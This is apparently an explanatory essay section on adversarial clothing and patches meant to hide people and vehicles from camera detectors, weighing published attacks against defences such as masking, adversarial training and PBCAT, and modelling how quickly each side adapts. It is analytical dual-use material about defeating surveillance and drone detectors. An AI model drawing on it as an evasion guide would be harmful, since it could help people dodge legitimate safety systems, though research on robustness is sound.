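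The one public demonstration was in August 2026, around the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media wrapped a Toyota Yaris and drove it past a Flock Safety number-plate camera. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, reports that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing, and that the wheels had been a challenge.

Carscoops (2026) gives a less favourable account of the video. Before the team wrapped the car, the camera's software was more than 90% confident that it had found a vehicle. According to Swearingen, it saves no picture when confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car after its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

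The measured result is a failure followed by a success, with one car and one camera. None of these accounts gives the number of times the car drove past or mentions a control. Covering the windows removes a cue whatever the print, so a car wrapped all over in an ordinary busy print might also have evaded the camera. The other claims come from Swearingen, who is selling T-shirts and hoodies with the patterns through a crowdfunding campaign that asked for $5,000 and has passed $40,000. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns private so that camera makers can't prepare for them, which is sensible but also prevents independent testing. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) makes a sound point that applies to the whole market: "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology."

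### A few seconds of video

A pattern might make the machine's detector miss the wearer in 80% of frames. Three seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 90 frames, so the detector would still find the wearer in 18 of them on average. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of no detection would be $0.8^{90}$, or about two in a billion. Zhang and colleagues make the same calculation for a pattern that works 99% of the time and get one detection every 3.3 seconds.

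This calculation assumes that errors are uncorrelated between frames. Real errors are correlated because neighbouring frames look alike. The average is still 18 detections, but they are bunched together. If all 90 frames were identical, the wearer would escape detection completely in 80% of encounters and be detected in every frame in the other 20%. If the frames were identical within each half-second but independent between half-seconds, there would be only six separate trials, and the chance of escaping detection in all of them would be $0.8^6$, or 26%.

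The walking outfit designed by Zhou and colleagues allows a rough check, because it beat YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames but in every frame of only 39.6% of the three-second clips. Independent trials with an 86.2% chance of a miss would give that result if there were

$$m=\frac{\ln 0.396}{\ln 0.862}\approx 6.2$$

of them per clip. In other words, three seconds of film put the clothes to the test about six times, and not 90. This is a loose estimate, because some clips were simply filmed from better angles than others. If it held for longer periods, the chance of staying hidden would be about 16% after six seconds and well under 1% after twenty.

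Correlation helps only while the view stays the same. A person who walks, turns or bends keeps showing the camera new folds and angles, and the pattern may fail at each change. Someone who has to rely on a pattern is probably better off standing still if the machine is also still.

### What tracking adds

Most machines that have to follow something use a tracker to link what they detect from frame to frame. The tracker keeps a list of objects with their positions and speeds. For every new frame, it predicts where each object should be, matches the detector's boxes to those predictions, and corrects its estimates. If no box matches an object, the tracker keeps it on the list for a while and continues to predict its position, since a person may only have passed behind a post.

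This cuts both ways for someone in hiding. To avoid chasing false alarms, a tracker often waits for several detections before it starts a track, say three in five frames. If the detector finds the wearer in 20% of frames, independently, the chance of meeting that rule in any given five frames is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2+\binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8+0.2^5\approx 0.058$$

Three seconds contain 18 separate runs of five frames, so the chance of starting a track is at least $1-0.942^{18}$, or about 66%. That is still bad for the wearer, though far better than the near certainty of at least one detection. Correlation between detections reduces this advantage somewhat, because clustered detections meet the rule more easily.

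Once a machine is tracking someone, a pattern that hides them in four frames out of five no longer works if the tracker can bridge the gaps. Zhang and colleagues think even one detection every 3.3 seconds is enough for a clever program to follow a vehicle. That seems plausible on an empty road. In a crowd, though, a person walking at normal speed moves more than four metres in that time, and the tracker could easily attach the next detection to somebody else.

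Trackers can also fail badly without any camouflage. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Zhang and colleagues, citing the official investigation, explain that the software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, and whenever the label was "other", the software treated the object as stationary. It therefore never had enough history to predict that the pedestrian would step into the car's path.

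A pattern that only changes the label, like the one that made detectors call the Peugeot a vase or a suitcase, might hide someone's movements from a tracker like Uber's, which discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed. This is weak protection because developers can fix the flaw. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions, and the investigators report that this version would have prevented the collision.

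### Lidar, radar and sound

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A surface 30 metres away returns a pulse after 200 nanoseconds, whatever its colour or pattern, although a very dark surface returns less light, which can shorten the distance at which the lidar can detect it. The lidar builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from these pulses, and a printed shirt leaves the wearer's outline in that cloud almost unchanged. The points thin out with distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they land about 10 cm apart at 30 metres, so a person half a metre wide gets only about five points per row. The software that labels the points may fail to recognise a person, but it can still register that something solid is there.

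Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through ordinary clothing and work in darkness and fog. It gives a poor outline but measures speed directly, because movement shifts the frequency of the returning wave by

$$\Delta f=\frac{2vf_0}{c}$$

where $v$ is the speed towards the radar, $f_0$ the frequency of the wave and $c$ the speed of light. Someone approaching a 77 GHz car radar at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second shifts the wave by about 720 hertz, which is easy to measure. Someone who stands still, or crosses at right angles, produces hardly any shift and is harder to separate from the walls and parked cars behind them.

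Radar software can also be fooled. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images taken from the air, and the detector's mean AP fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its mean AP back up to 56%. Reflectors also make bright spots that would attract any human analyst's attention, so Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide.

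Sound is the only one of these signals that readily goes around corners. Two microphones 20 cm apart receive a noise from the side about 0.6 milliseconds apart, and from that delay a machine can work out the direction of a footstep or a voice. A microphone would have picked up the Marines giggling under their cardboard box. A flying drone has to listen over the noise of its own rotors, but a robot standing quietly in a corridor doesn't. Zhang and colleagues lowered the accuracy of speaker-recognition software from 82% to 56% by adding static to recordings. This makes a speaker harder to identify, but any voice can still give away someone in hiding.

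How much extra sensors help a machine depends on how it combines their readings. As an invented example, suppose a printed pattern makes the camera miss its wearer 80% of the time, lidar and radar each miss 10% of the time, and the misses are independent. A machine that reacts to any one sensor misses the wearer in $0.8\times0.1\times0.1=0.8\%$ of cases. A machine that takes a majority vote misses them in 15.4%, because when the camera fails, only one other sensor has to fail for the vote to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against simple voting for this reason, and point out that two of the Uber car's three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. Reacting to any one sensor avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

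Some clothes can already beat a visible and a thermal camera together, but they do it with patterns on the surface of the cloth. Hiding from lidar requires changing the body's shape, and hiding from a microphone requires keeping quiet, so a printed garment can't do either. The wearer's best hope is that the machine lacks these sensors, which is realistic for a small, cheap drone because every added sensor costs money, adds weight and uses power.

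### Machines that move to get a better view

A robot can also walk around the wearer. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes a program that uses movement against adversarial patches. One part combines the current image with a running summary of earlier ones to identify the face or object, and the other uses the same summary to decide where the camera should go next. After a few rounds, the program has seldom had to rely on a single misleading view. In tests on face recognition and object detection, it lowered the average success rate of types of attack not used in its training by 95%, which would take an attack that works 80% of the time down to 4%.

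Its 2025 successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, plans several moves ahead and learns by trial and error which ones pay off. It rewards moves that make the answer more accurate and less uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes". At $p=0.5$ the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible, and at 0.95 it is 0.29.

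The patterned shirt on the woman in the doorway lowered her best score to 0.32, which kept her off the list but would not stop such a machine from approaching. If the score is treated as a probability, it leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty, so the machine has a strong reason to look from another side. A score of 0.05 would leave only 0.29 bits, the same as a score of 0.95, and the machine might well move on. But a robot on patrol changes its viewpoint even when it has no uncertainty to resolve, and the shirt has to work from each new angle.

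## How detectors are hardened against patterns

A robot can keep its existing detector and get better views by walking around the wearer, but the makers of a fixed camera have to change how its software handles each image. They can mask the pattern in the image, limit the extreme values it produces inside the network, or train the detector on images containing adversarial patterns until the patterns lose most of their effect. A few defences come with a narrow mathematical guarantee. Researchers develop these methods to protect ordinary cameras and cars, but whoever builds or controls a hostile machine could use them too.

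### Covering up the pattern

The most common defences work on the image before the detector receives it. A program finds the areas that look like an adversarial pattern, blacks them out or blurs them, and passes the result to an unmodified detector. Zheng and colleagues found that filling the areas with black generally works. If a black square covers a person's chest, the detector can often still recognise the person from the head and legs.

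The difficult step is to decide what looks like a pattern. LGS, a defence from 2019, marks areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi, from 2023, marks areas with high entropy, which here measures how varied the pixels are:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pixels in a small window that have brightness level $k$. A window of plain grey cloth has an entropy of 0, and a window divided equally among 16 brightness levels has an entropy of 4 bits. Other defences learn the difference from examples. SAC trains a network to outline patches, and NAPGuard trains a detector solely to find them. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models trained on ordinary images to find areas that don't resemble those images.

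All of these defences can mistake something harmless for an attack. PAD, one of the strongest in digital tests by Zheng and colleagues, did worse than many others on photographs of printed patches because it tended to mark the people as patches.

When patterned clothing covers most of the body, a program that masks the pattern also masks the person. Zheng and colleagues found that defences located larger patches more reliably but were worse at restoring detection of the people behind them.

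Masking can even hide people whose clothes have no computed pattern. In a digital test in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, the detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 88.5% on simulated people in a random texture, but only 48.5% with the masking defence SAC. A household's random print might therefore work better against a machine with this defence than against one without it, though this is unlikely. Most of the other defences tested made little difference with the random texture, and SAC had no measurable effect on printed clothes in the same study.

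A program that learns from examples also depends on which examples it has. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) says that a shortage of patch collections has held defences back, and that many remain vulnerable to patches they weren't trained on. Zheng and colleagues measured how much a larger collection helps. When people wore a pattern called AdvCloak, the detector's average precision (AP) with the SAC defence was only 4.17%. Retraining SAC on many other patches, but not on AdvCloak, raised the AP to 71.29%. With another defence, Ad-YOLO, the same retraining raised the AP against that pattern only from 18.29% to 22.36%. Across three defences and seven attacks, the average gain was 15.09 percentage points.

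### How a pattern can give its wearer away

A machine that has found a pattern can treat it as a sign that somebody is there instead of removing it.

Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, measured how serious this problem is. The first test used ten existing patches, pasted onto satellite images. A detector trained to find them scored 0.999 on the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

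$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Van Etten computed 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, from 0.55 on bare vehicles to 0.38. But the patch detector's average F1 was 0.68, which is 24% higher than 0.55, so Van Etten concluded that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the bare vehicles. Against a machine that ran both detectors, most of the patches would have been worse than no camouflage.

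Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were also easier to find. Two black-and-white patches mostly escaped the patch detector, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suspects they looked too different from the ten training patches.

These results are four years old and come from patches pasted digitally onto vehicles, so they don't show how often a machine would spot a patterned shirt. Later patch detectors still have trouble with some designs. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the areas NAPGuard marked had an overlap (IoU) of 77% with one kind of garish patch, but only 11% with a more natural-looking kind. The natural-looking patches were also much worse at hiding people. Undefended detectors had an AP of more than 70% on people wearing them, compared with 34–44% for three garish kinds.

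NAPGuard did no better with full clothing. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, the detector got the same results on four sets of printed clothes with NAPGuard as without it, which suggests that NAPGuard marked none of the patterns. But it had been trained on patches, not clothes. A developer who expected people to wear a particular published design could train a detector on it, much as Newdick suggested drones could search for zebra stripes.

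### Limiting the numbers inside the network

Each position in a detector's internal grid holds a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Patches tend to produce unusually long vectors, which can overwhelm the cues around them. A 2021 defence called Feature Norm Clipping sets a ceiling on their length. In simplified form, it replaces each vector $v$ with

$$v'=v\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

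where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the vector's length and $c$ is the ceiling. In an invented example with a ceiling of 15, a vector of length 10 from an ordinary coat stays as it is, while a vector of length 60 from a patch shrinks to a quarter of its size. The defence doesn't have to decide where a patch begins and ends, and it doesn't erase any of the image.

Clipping limits how strongly a pattern can affect each position, but not how many positions the pattern covers. In a digital test in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, clipping kept the average precision (AP) of Faster R-CNN above 53% against patches of the usual size, compared with 37.3% without clipping. AP stayed above 53% even against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, but the advantage disappeared as the adaptive patches grew.

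### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. It turns the calculation behind an adversarial pattern into part of the training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, $\theta$ stands for its learned numbers, $x$ is a training image and $y$ is the correct set of boxes. The loss $L$ is high when the detector's boxes are wrong. The inner part searches a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the detector to keep that loss low on average over the training images. The computer alternates between the two, so it attacks each improved version of the detector anew.

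Suppose one detector has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 0.9 under the worst permitted change, while another has losses of 0.2 and 0.4 (these numbers are also invented). Ordinary training favours the first, while adversarial training favours the second, which is much harder to fool but slightly worse on ordinary images.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ determines what the detector learns to resist. Most adversarial training permits a faint change to every pixel in the image. This is mathematically convenient, but an adversarial shirt makes a large change to one part of the image. Detectors can be trained on patches instead, but according to *TRACE*, a paper on hardening detectors, conventional adversarial training often overfits to specific patches. Changing the network's design has helped only partly. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that RobustDet,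 which adjusts its processing according to whether an image seems to be attacked, still scored at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of change. Its program puts a patch at a random place on a person, divides the patch into small pieces, and keeps the half of the pieces that most affect the detector's errors. It then adds faint noise to the whole image. Training with larger patches went badly, perhaps because a large patch covers too much of the person for the detector to learn anything.

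The faint noise was essential. Training on patches alone gave the detector an AP of 1.6% against the 2022 clothing texture and 0.8% against the 2023 camouflage. Adding the noise raised these to 24.9% and 19.5%. Adding the selection of pieces as well brought the finished detector to 60.2% and 56.4%, compared with 0.2% and 0.3% for the same model without defences. These results are for Faster R-CNN in digital tests under adaptive attack, meaning the clothing patterns were computed against the hardened detector itself.

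The gains varied on other detectors. FCOS, a one-stage detector, reached 55.1% against the texture but only 26.0% against the camouflage. DN-DETR, a transformer, reached only 16.8% against the texture but 56.8% against the camouflage. Because the method worked so unevenly on three detectors, it may do quite badly on a fourth.

Adversarial training repeatedly shows a detector adversarial patterns on people. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, warn that the detector can also learn to treat the pattern itself as evidence that a person is present. A driverless car with this fault might brake for a patterned curtain. The fault is worse for someone in hiding, because a patterned shirt could make the machine more likely to detect its wearer.

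### Guarantees for small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can make it fail on a given image, even if the patch's designer knows exactly how the defence works. ObjectSeeker, for example, blanks out different parts of the image and runs the detector on each version. If the patch is small enough, it is hidden in at least one version that still shows enough of the person to detect.

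ObjectSeeker must be given the possible number of patches and their size, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) similarly criticises PatchCleanser, another defence that covers parts of the image, for requiring the patch's size in advance. Clothing breaks the assumption behind such proofs, because a mask large enough to remove a patterned shirt and trousers also removes most of the person.

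Certified defences do worse on average than the best uncertified ones, even against patches that suit them. When Zheng and colleagues put one patch on each person and ran YOLOv3, its average precision (AP) was 32.2% without a defence, 69.2% with the certified ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with the uncertified NutNet. A factory that has to rule out attacks with one small sticker might accept lower precision for a guarantee, but the guarantee would be of little use to a machine looking for people in arbitrary clothes.

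### One benchmark for eleven defences

Earlier papers tested each defence against different attacks, so it was hard to tell which worked best. Zheng and colleagues put 11 defences through a common set of tests with 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Their collection has 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images. The main comparison covers the nine defences without a guarantee:

| Defence | How it finds the pattern | Mean AP for people, % | Lowest AP, % | Seconds per image |
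|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | – |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.53 | 55.79 | 0.07 |
| PAD | Areas that don't belong to the scene | 76.12 | 40.99 | 32 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94 | 46.93 | 0.46 |
| LGS | Sharp pixel changes | 71.58 | 29.55 | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | Trained patch detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 0.06 |
| SAC | Trained to outline patches | 60.88 | 20.62 | 0.04 |
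| Jedi | High entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | Overactive features | 56.71 | 6.43 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12 |

The best defence, NutNet, raised the mean AP by about 46 points, with the largest gains on the most vulnerable detectors. It raised the AP of Deformable DETR, a transformer, from 4.56% to 66.56% under attack. YOLOv7 was already fairly robust, and its AP fell slightly with NutNet, from 65.14% to 63.66%.

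PAD scores nearly as well, but it takes about half a minute per image, long enough for a person to walk more than 40 metres.

The patches in this comparison were computed against undefended detectors. That is a fair model of a person who doesn't know which defence a machine has, but we can infer little from it about a patch designer who does. In separate tests, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC failed easily, while PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender, which is last in the table, resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet, which is first.

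Zheng and colleagues think PAD and DIFFender held up because one is complex and the other partly random, which makes it hard to calculate a pattern that beats them. Such a pattern may still exist, though, and somebody may find an easier way to calculate it. Jedi and Zmask look for properties that patches seem to need to work, so a patch that avoids those properties also loses some of its effect. That seems like firmer protection, although Jedi did badly against a full set of patterned clothes.

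### One set of clothes against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* describes a shirt and trousers made to beat several defences at once, which were filmed on two people in their twenties. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) against Faster R-CNN, in per cent, for this set and for clothes computed only for the undefended detector.

| Defence added to the detector | Clothes for the undefended detector | Clothes for several defences |
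|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise | 5.47 | 64.84 |
| IDBD (masks busy areas) | 25.00 | 69.53 |
| UDF (adds a computed frame around the image) | 72.66 | 81.25 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 82.81 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 87.50 |
| APE (finds and clips abnormal features) | 92.19 | 94.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| Feature Norm Clipping | 95.31 | 98.44 |

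According to the paper's abstract, the clothes succeeded 96.06% of the time against the undefended detector, compared with 64.84% against the strongest of the nine defences. From the front, they succeeded in more than 80% of images against every defence. The designers considered only two of the defences when they computed the pattern, so its success against the other seven suggests that the defences share a weakness.

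The sample is small. The results come from two wearers, and all the percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per result. As in the 2022 tests, badly placed boxes also counted as misses.

The left-hand column is more realistic for someone facing an unfamiliar machine. Clothes computed without knowledge of the defence evaded detection 96% of the time when the detector had no adversarial training, but only about 5% of the time when it did. That training had used only faint noise, not clothes of any kind. The wearer would have had no way to tell beforehand whether the clothes would work.

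PBCAT was not one of the nine defences. The table included an older version of adversarial training, and the paper says its researchers knew of no adversarial training designed to protect object detectors from physical attacks. PBCAT is designed to do this, and the two papers share several authors from Tsinghua University. PBCAT's AP of 60.2% doesn't show that it would work against the clothes, because the papers tested different patterns. The 2022 texture has to repeat like wallpaper and the 2023 camouflage has to use only a few colours, but the clothes in the table had neither restriction.

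Both papers tested what appears to be the same noise-trained Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack. Its AP was far lower against the unrestricted pattern (5.97%) than against the texture (30.5%) or the camouflage (39.6%). PBCAT would probably do better, but its published figures don't show by how much.

There also appears to be no independent test of PBCAT. Li and colleagues did run it on four videos, supplied by the designers, of people in the 2022 and 2023 clothes, and it found the wearers in most frames. Those clothes had not been designed to defeat PBCAT. In digital tests against two kinds of patch computed for an undefended detector, PBCAT reached an AP of 90.9% and 86.3%. Someone wearing a published design could therefore expect a machine trained this way to find them. It is still unknown whether someone with a copy of the hardened detector could make clothes that beat it in the street.

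### Separating an image into coarse and fine detail

In April 2026, members of the same laboratory published another defence. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, start from the observation that computed patterns contain unusually strong contrasts at several scales. Their program measures these with a wavelet transform, which compares neighbouring pixels, then neighbouring blocks of pixels, and so on. For a square of four brightness values, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, one of its measurements is

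$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c)$$

which is the contrast between the right and left sides. If all four values are 0.5, $D$ is 0. If the left side is black (0) and the right side is white (1), $D$ is 1. Two similar measurements compare top with bottom and one diagonal with the other. Where the combined contrast is too strong, the program blurs the image.

Blurring, like masking, could remove a person along with the pattern. The program therefore runs the detector on several versions of the image, including one without blurring, and merges the resulting boxes.

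A designer who knows about the defence can use a pattern with weaker contrasts. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues combine the blurring with a detector adversarially trained on faint noise. They argue that only a strong pattern can fool such a detector, and that strong patterns trigger the blurring. They prove that faint changes to the pixels produce only weak contrasts, but their argument requires the reverse, that only faint changes produce weak contrasts. Since the proof doesn't establish this, the case for the combination depends on the tests.

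It did well in those tests. The table shows the AP (in per cent) of Faster R-CNN against adaptive attacks in digital tests, alongside the PBCAT results from the earlier paper.

| Pattern | No defence | Noise training | Blurring | Noise training and blurring | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (2019) | 37.0 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 88.0 | 77.6 |
| T-shirt patch (2019) | 8.9 | 9.6 | 60.2 | 62.0 | not tested |
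| Clothing texture (2022) | 0.2 | 29.1 | 15.9 | 70.1 | 60.2 |
| Camouflage clothing (2023) | 0.3 | 39.6 | 4.7 | 54.6 | 56.4 |

Blurring alone did almost nothing against the camouflage, whose restricted colours also limit its contrasts. Combining the two defences worked much better than using either one alone, against both kinds of clothing. The combination is about as strong overall as PBCAT. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't include PBCAT in their comparison, so the last column comes from a separate set of attacks.

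The wearer still gets some benefit in all these results. PBCAT had an AP of 92.5% on simulated people without adversarial clothes, so a pattern made specifically for it removed more than 30 points. The spectral defence, like PBCAT, was weaker on some other detectors, and reached only 31.8% on FCOS against the camouflage.

Zhang and colleagues also used footage of real people in the 2022 and 2023 clothes. The undefended detector had an AP of 0.23% for the texture and 5.94% for the camouflage. Noise training raised these to 99.01% and 100%, and the combination scored 100% on both. This agrees with the 5% success rate for clothes tested against a defence they weren't designed to beat. Two of the best-known garments in the field therefore give almost no protection against a detector hardened by a method that predates PBCAT. Neither paper tested printed clothes designed to beat its own defence,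 the physical test that would matter most to a determined designer.

### What hardening costs

Adversarial training can make a detector less accurate on images without adversarial patterns. On one standard set of such photographs, PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's AP only from 96.2% to 95.4%. On a broader test that included many kinds of object and required more accurate bounding boxes, the spectral combination lowered the score from 0.374 to 0.349. Most makers could probably accept these losses.

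The widely used YOLO detectors are harder to protect. Li and colleagues tested none of them because successful adversarial training starts from a network that has already had such training on a very large image collection, and no suitable network was available for YOLO. Zhang and colleagues tried the older noise training on YOLOv8 and found a severe trade-off between accuracy and resistance. Even after they replaced the main part of the network with a more common design, the hardened YOLOv8 had an AP of only 66% on ordinary photographs, compared with 96% for the hardened Faster R-CNN. It would therefore overlook many people in plain clothes in exchange for finding a few in patterned ones.

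Noise-trained detectors are also worse at finding objects that appear small in the image, such as people far away. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, the clothes became less effective at greater distances against most defences, but not against adversarial training.

Some defences need extra computing time only during training, while others need it whenever the detector runs. PBCAT needed 44 hours on eight graphics cards to train Faster R-CNN, compared with 34 hours for noise training. It should add no delay once the machine is in use, because it changes only the numbers inside the detector. A defence that processes each image adds a delay to each one. The full spectral defence increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on a single graphics card, which cuts the rate from about 44 images a second to 18. A version that prepared only one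 blurred image took 23.3 milliseconds, but its AP against the 2019 patch was 78.9%, compared with the full version's 88.0%. A small drone with a weak processor might need the faster version, while a parked robot with mains power could run the full one.

Thermal cameras have received less attention. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) uses adversarial training to harden detectors for infrared images. It tests them against digital changes to pixels and problems such as image noise, so it doesn't show how well they would detect a real person wearing a heat-blocking coat.

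Hardening a detector against computed patterns also does little against disguises and movements that don't rely on them. A cardboard box may have no strong contrasts to blur, and a somersaulting Marine has no patch to mask. Adversarial training adds patterns to the people already in the training images, but it doesn't add new disguises or postures.

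## How quickly each side can adapt

A cardboard box may hide someone even from a hardened detector, but once the developers hear about the box, they can add boxes to the training images. The people in hiding then need a new disguise. How long any disguise works depends on how fast each side finds out what the other has done and responds.

### From one disguise to the next

The cycle starts when somebody wears a disguise and a machine fails to detect them. The machine's developers, or software that does their work, have to notice the failure, collect and label images of the disguise, retrain the detector, and install the new version on the machines. The old disguise then stops working, and when its wearers discover this, they make another.

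Missed detections are hard to notice because they leave so little trace. The detector's only record of the woman in the doorway was an empty list. Unless someone discovers the miss, it can't be used to improve the detector. Retraining could even reinforce the mistake if developers let the fooled detector label its own footage, because the woman would go into the next training set as part of the background.

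A miss is usually discovered through a second source of information. Lidar might register something solid where the camera's software found nobody, or the same detector might find the woman a second later from another angle. A person might review the video, or the machine might fail at its task badly enough for someone to investigate.

Connected machines have a large advantage here. If $m$ machines share their records, each misses $k$ disguised people a day, and each miss has a probability $q$ of coming to light, the average wait for the first discovery is about

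$$T=\frac{1}{mkq}$$

days. Suppose each machine misses one person a day and one miss in a hundred comes to light (all the durations and rates in this example and the next are invented). A machine working alone waits 100 days on average. A fleet of 500 waits 0.2 days, or about five hours, and a single encounter can then alert all of them. The number of misses also rises with the number of people who wear the disguise, so a popular design is likely to have a shorter life than one that stays in the cupboard until somebody needs it.

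One encounter may not provide enough images for retraining. Developers may therefore have to render more, as they might for the striped trucks, and make sure automatic filters don't discard them.

Hardening a detector takes days of computing, and with PBCAT it took less than two. Testing may take longer, because a detector that has learned to find people under boxes might also mistake parcels for people. The maker of a driverless car has to check for such errors, but a hostile controller may not care about them.

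Installing the new version requires contact with the machines, and some can't be contacted. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the V2U, a Russian drone that has probably chosen its own targets in combat. Ukrainian analysts examined intercepted V2Us and found none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control them. Such a drone presumably gets its detector before launch and sends back no footage of the people it missed. The next batch may still be better, because Russian companies with both civilian and military customers retrain their models continuously, and drone builders use feedback from the front to change their designs.

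The wearers also face delays. They first have to find out that the old disguise has failed, often because a machine has found someone, who may not be able to warn the others. They can then repaint a truck quickly, but a computed pattern for clothing has to be generated, printed and sewn before anyone can wear it.

### How much of the time a disguise works

Let $P$ be the number of days from the first use of a disguise until the machines have a detector that defeats it, and $U$ the number of days from then until the wearers have a replacement. Over many cycles, the share of time in which they have a working disguise is

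$$S=\frac{P}{P+U}$$

$P$ is the sum of the machine side's delays. In every row of the table below except the last, the wearers need 60 days to replace a disguise, including 10 days to find out that the old one has failed.

| Case | Noticing | Collecting and labelling | Retraining and testing | Installing | Days with a working disguise | Days without | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
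| Retraining takes three months | 60 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 60 | 75% |
| Retraining takes a month | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Retraining takes three days | 60 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 93 | 60 | 61% |
| Noticing is also fast | 1 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 34 | 60 | 36% |
| Noticing is slow, wearers are fast | 60 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 90% |

Cutting the retraining time from 90 days to three lowers the share only from 75% to 61%, because noticing the misses still takes 60 of the remaining 93 days. Even instant retraining would leave the share at 60%. A day saved at any step has the same effect, so the longest delay matters most, which is retraining when it takes months and noticing when retraining takes days. If the developers never notice the misses, $P$ has no limit and the disguise keeps working until they change the detector for some other reason.

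These shares overstate the wearers' protection. In the third row, a disguise that hides people in 80% of encounters while it works would hide them in about 49% of encounters overall, assuming it gives no protection after it fails. The ten days before the wearers find out that it has failed are probably the most dangerous of the cycle, because they still trust it.

The example also assumes that each new detector defeats only the disguise its developers have seen. But training on faint noise defeated two well-known sets of adversarial clothing that were not used in the training. If a detector generalises that well, it may already defeat the wearers' replacement disguise before they first use it.

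### The advantage of choosing last

Speed matters partly because it determines which side can respond to the other. Suppose people can wear disguise A or B, and the developers have time to train the detector on only one. The table gives the chance that the wearer stays hidden, again with invented numbers.

| | Detector trained on A | Detector trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer in A | 10% | 80% |
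| Wearer in B | 80% | 10% |

If the wearer chooses after learning how the developers trained the detector, the chance of staying hidden is 80%. If the developers choose after seeing the disguise, it is 10%. The disguises and the detectors are the same in both cases, and only the order has changed. In general, if $h(d,\theta)$ is the chance that disguise $d$ hides its wearer from detector $\theta$,

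$$\max_d\,\min_\theta\,h(d,\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta\,\max_d\,h(d,\theta)$$

The wearer commits first on the left and the developers respond, and the order is reversed on the right. A side that knows the other's choice is never worse off for moving last.

Laboratory studies of adaptive attacks nearly always let the wearer adapt last. The designers compute a pattern against a finished detector and measure the result before anyone can retrain the detector. This is the right way to measure how serious a detector's weaknesses are, but it overstates the prospects of someone who meets a machine months after making a shirt, because the detector may have been retrained in the meantime.

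People can sometimes regain the advantage of adapting last. Analysts have already taken enemy V2Us apart. If they can also extract the detector from a captured machine, they can compute a pattern to defeat a model already in the field, and every machine with the same software will share the weakness until its next update. A family couldn't do this, but an army or a university might do it for them.

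When neither side knows the other's choice, being unpredictable helps. A wearer who picks A or B by tossing a coin stays hidden 45% of the time, no matter how the developers trained the detector. That is worse than 80% but much better than 10%.

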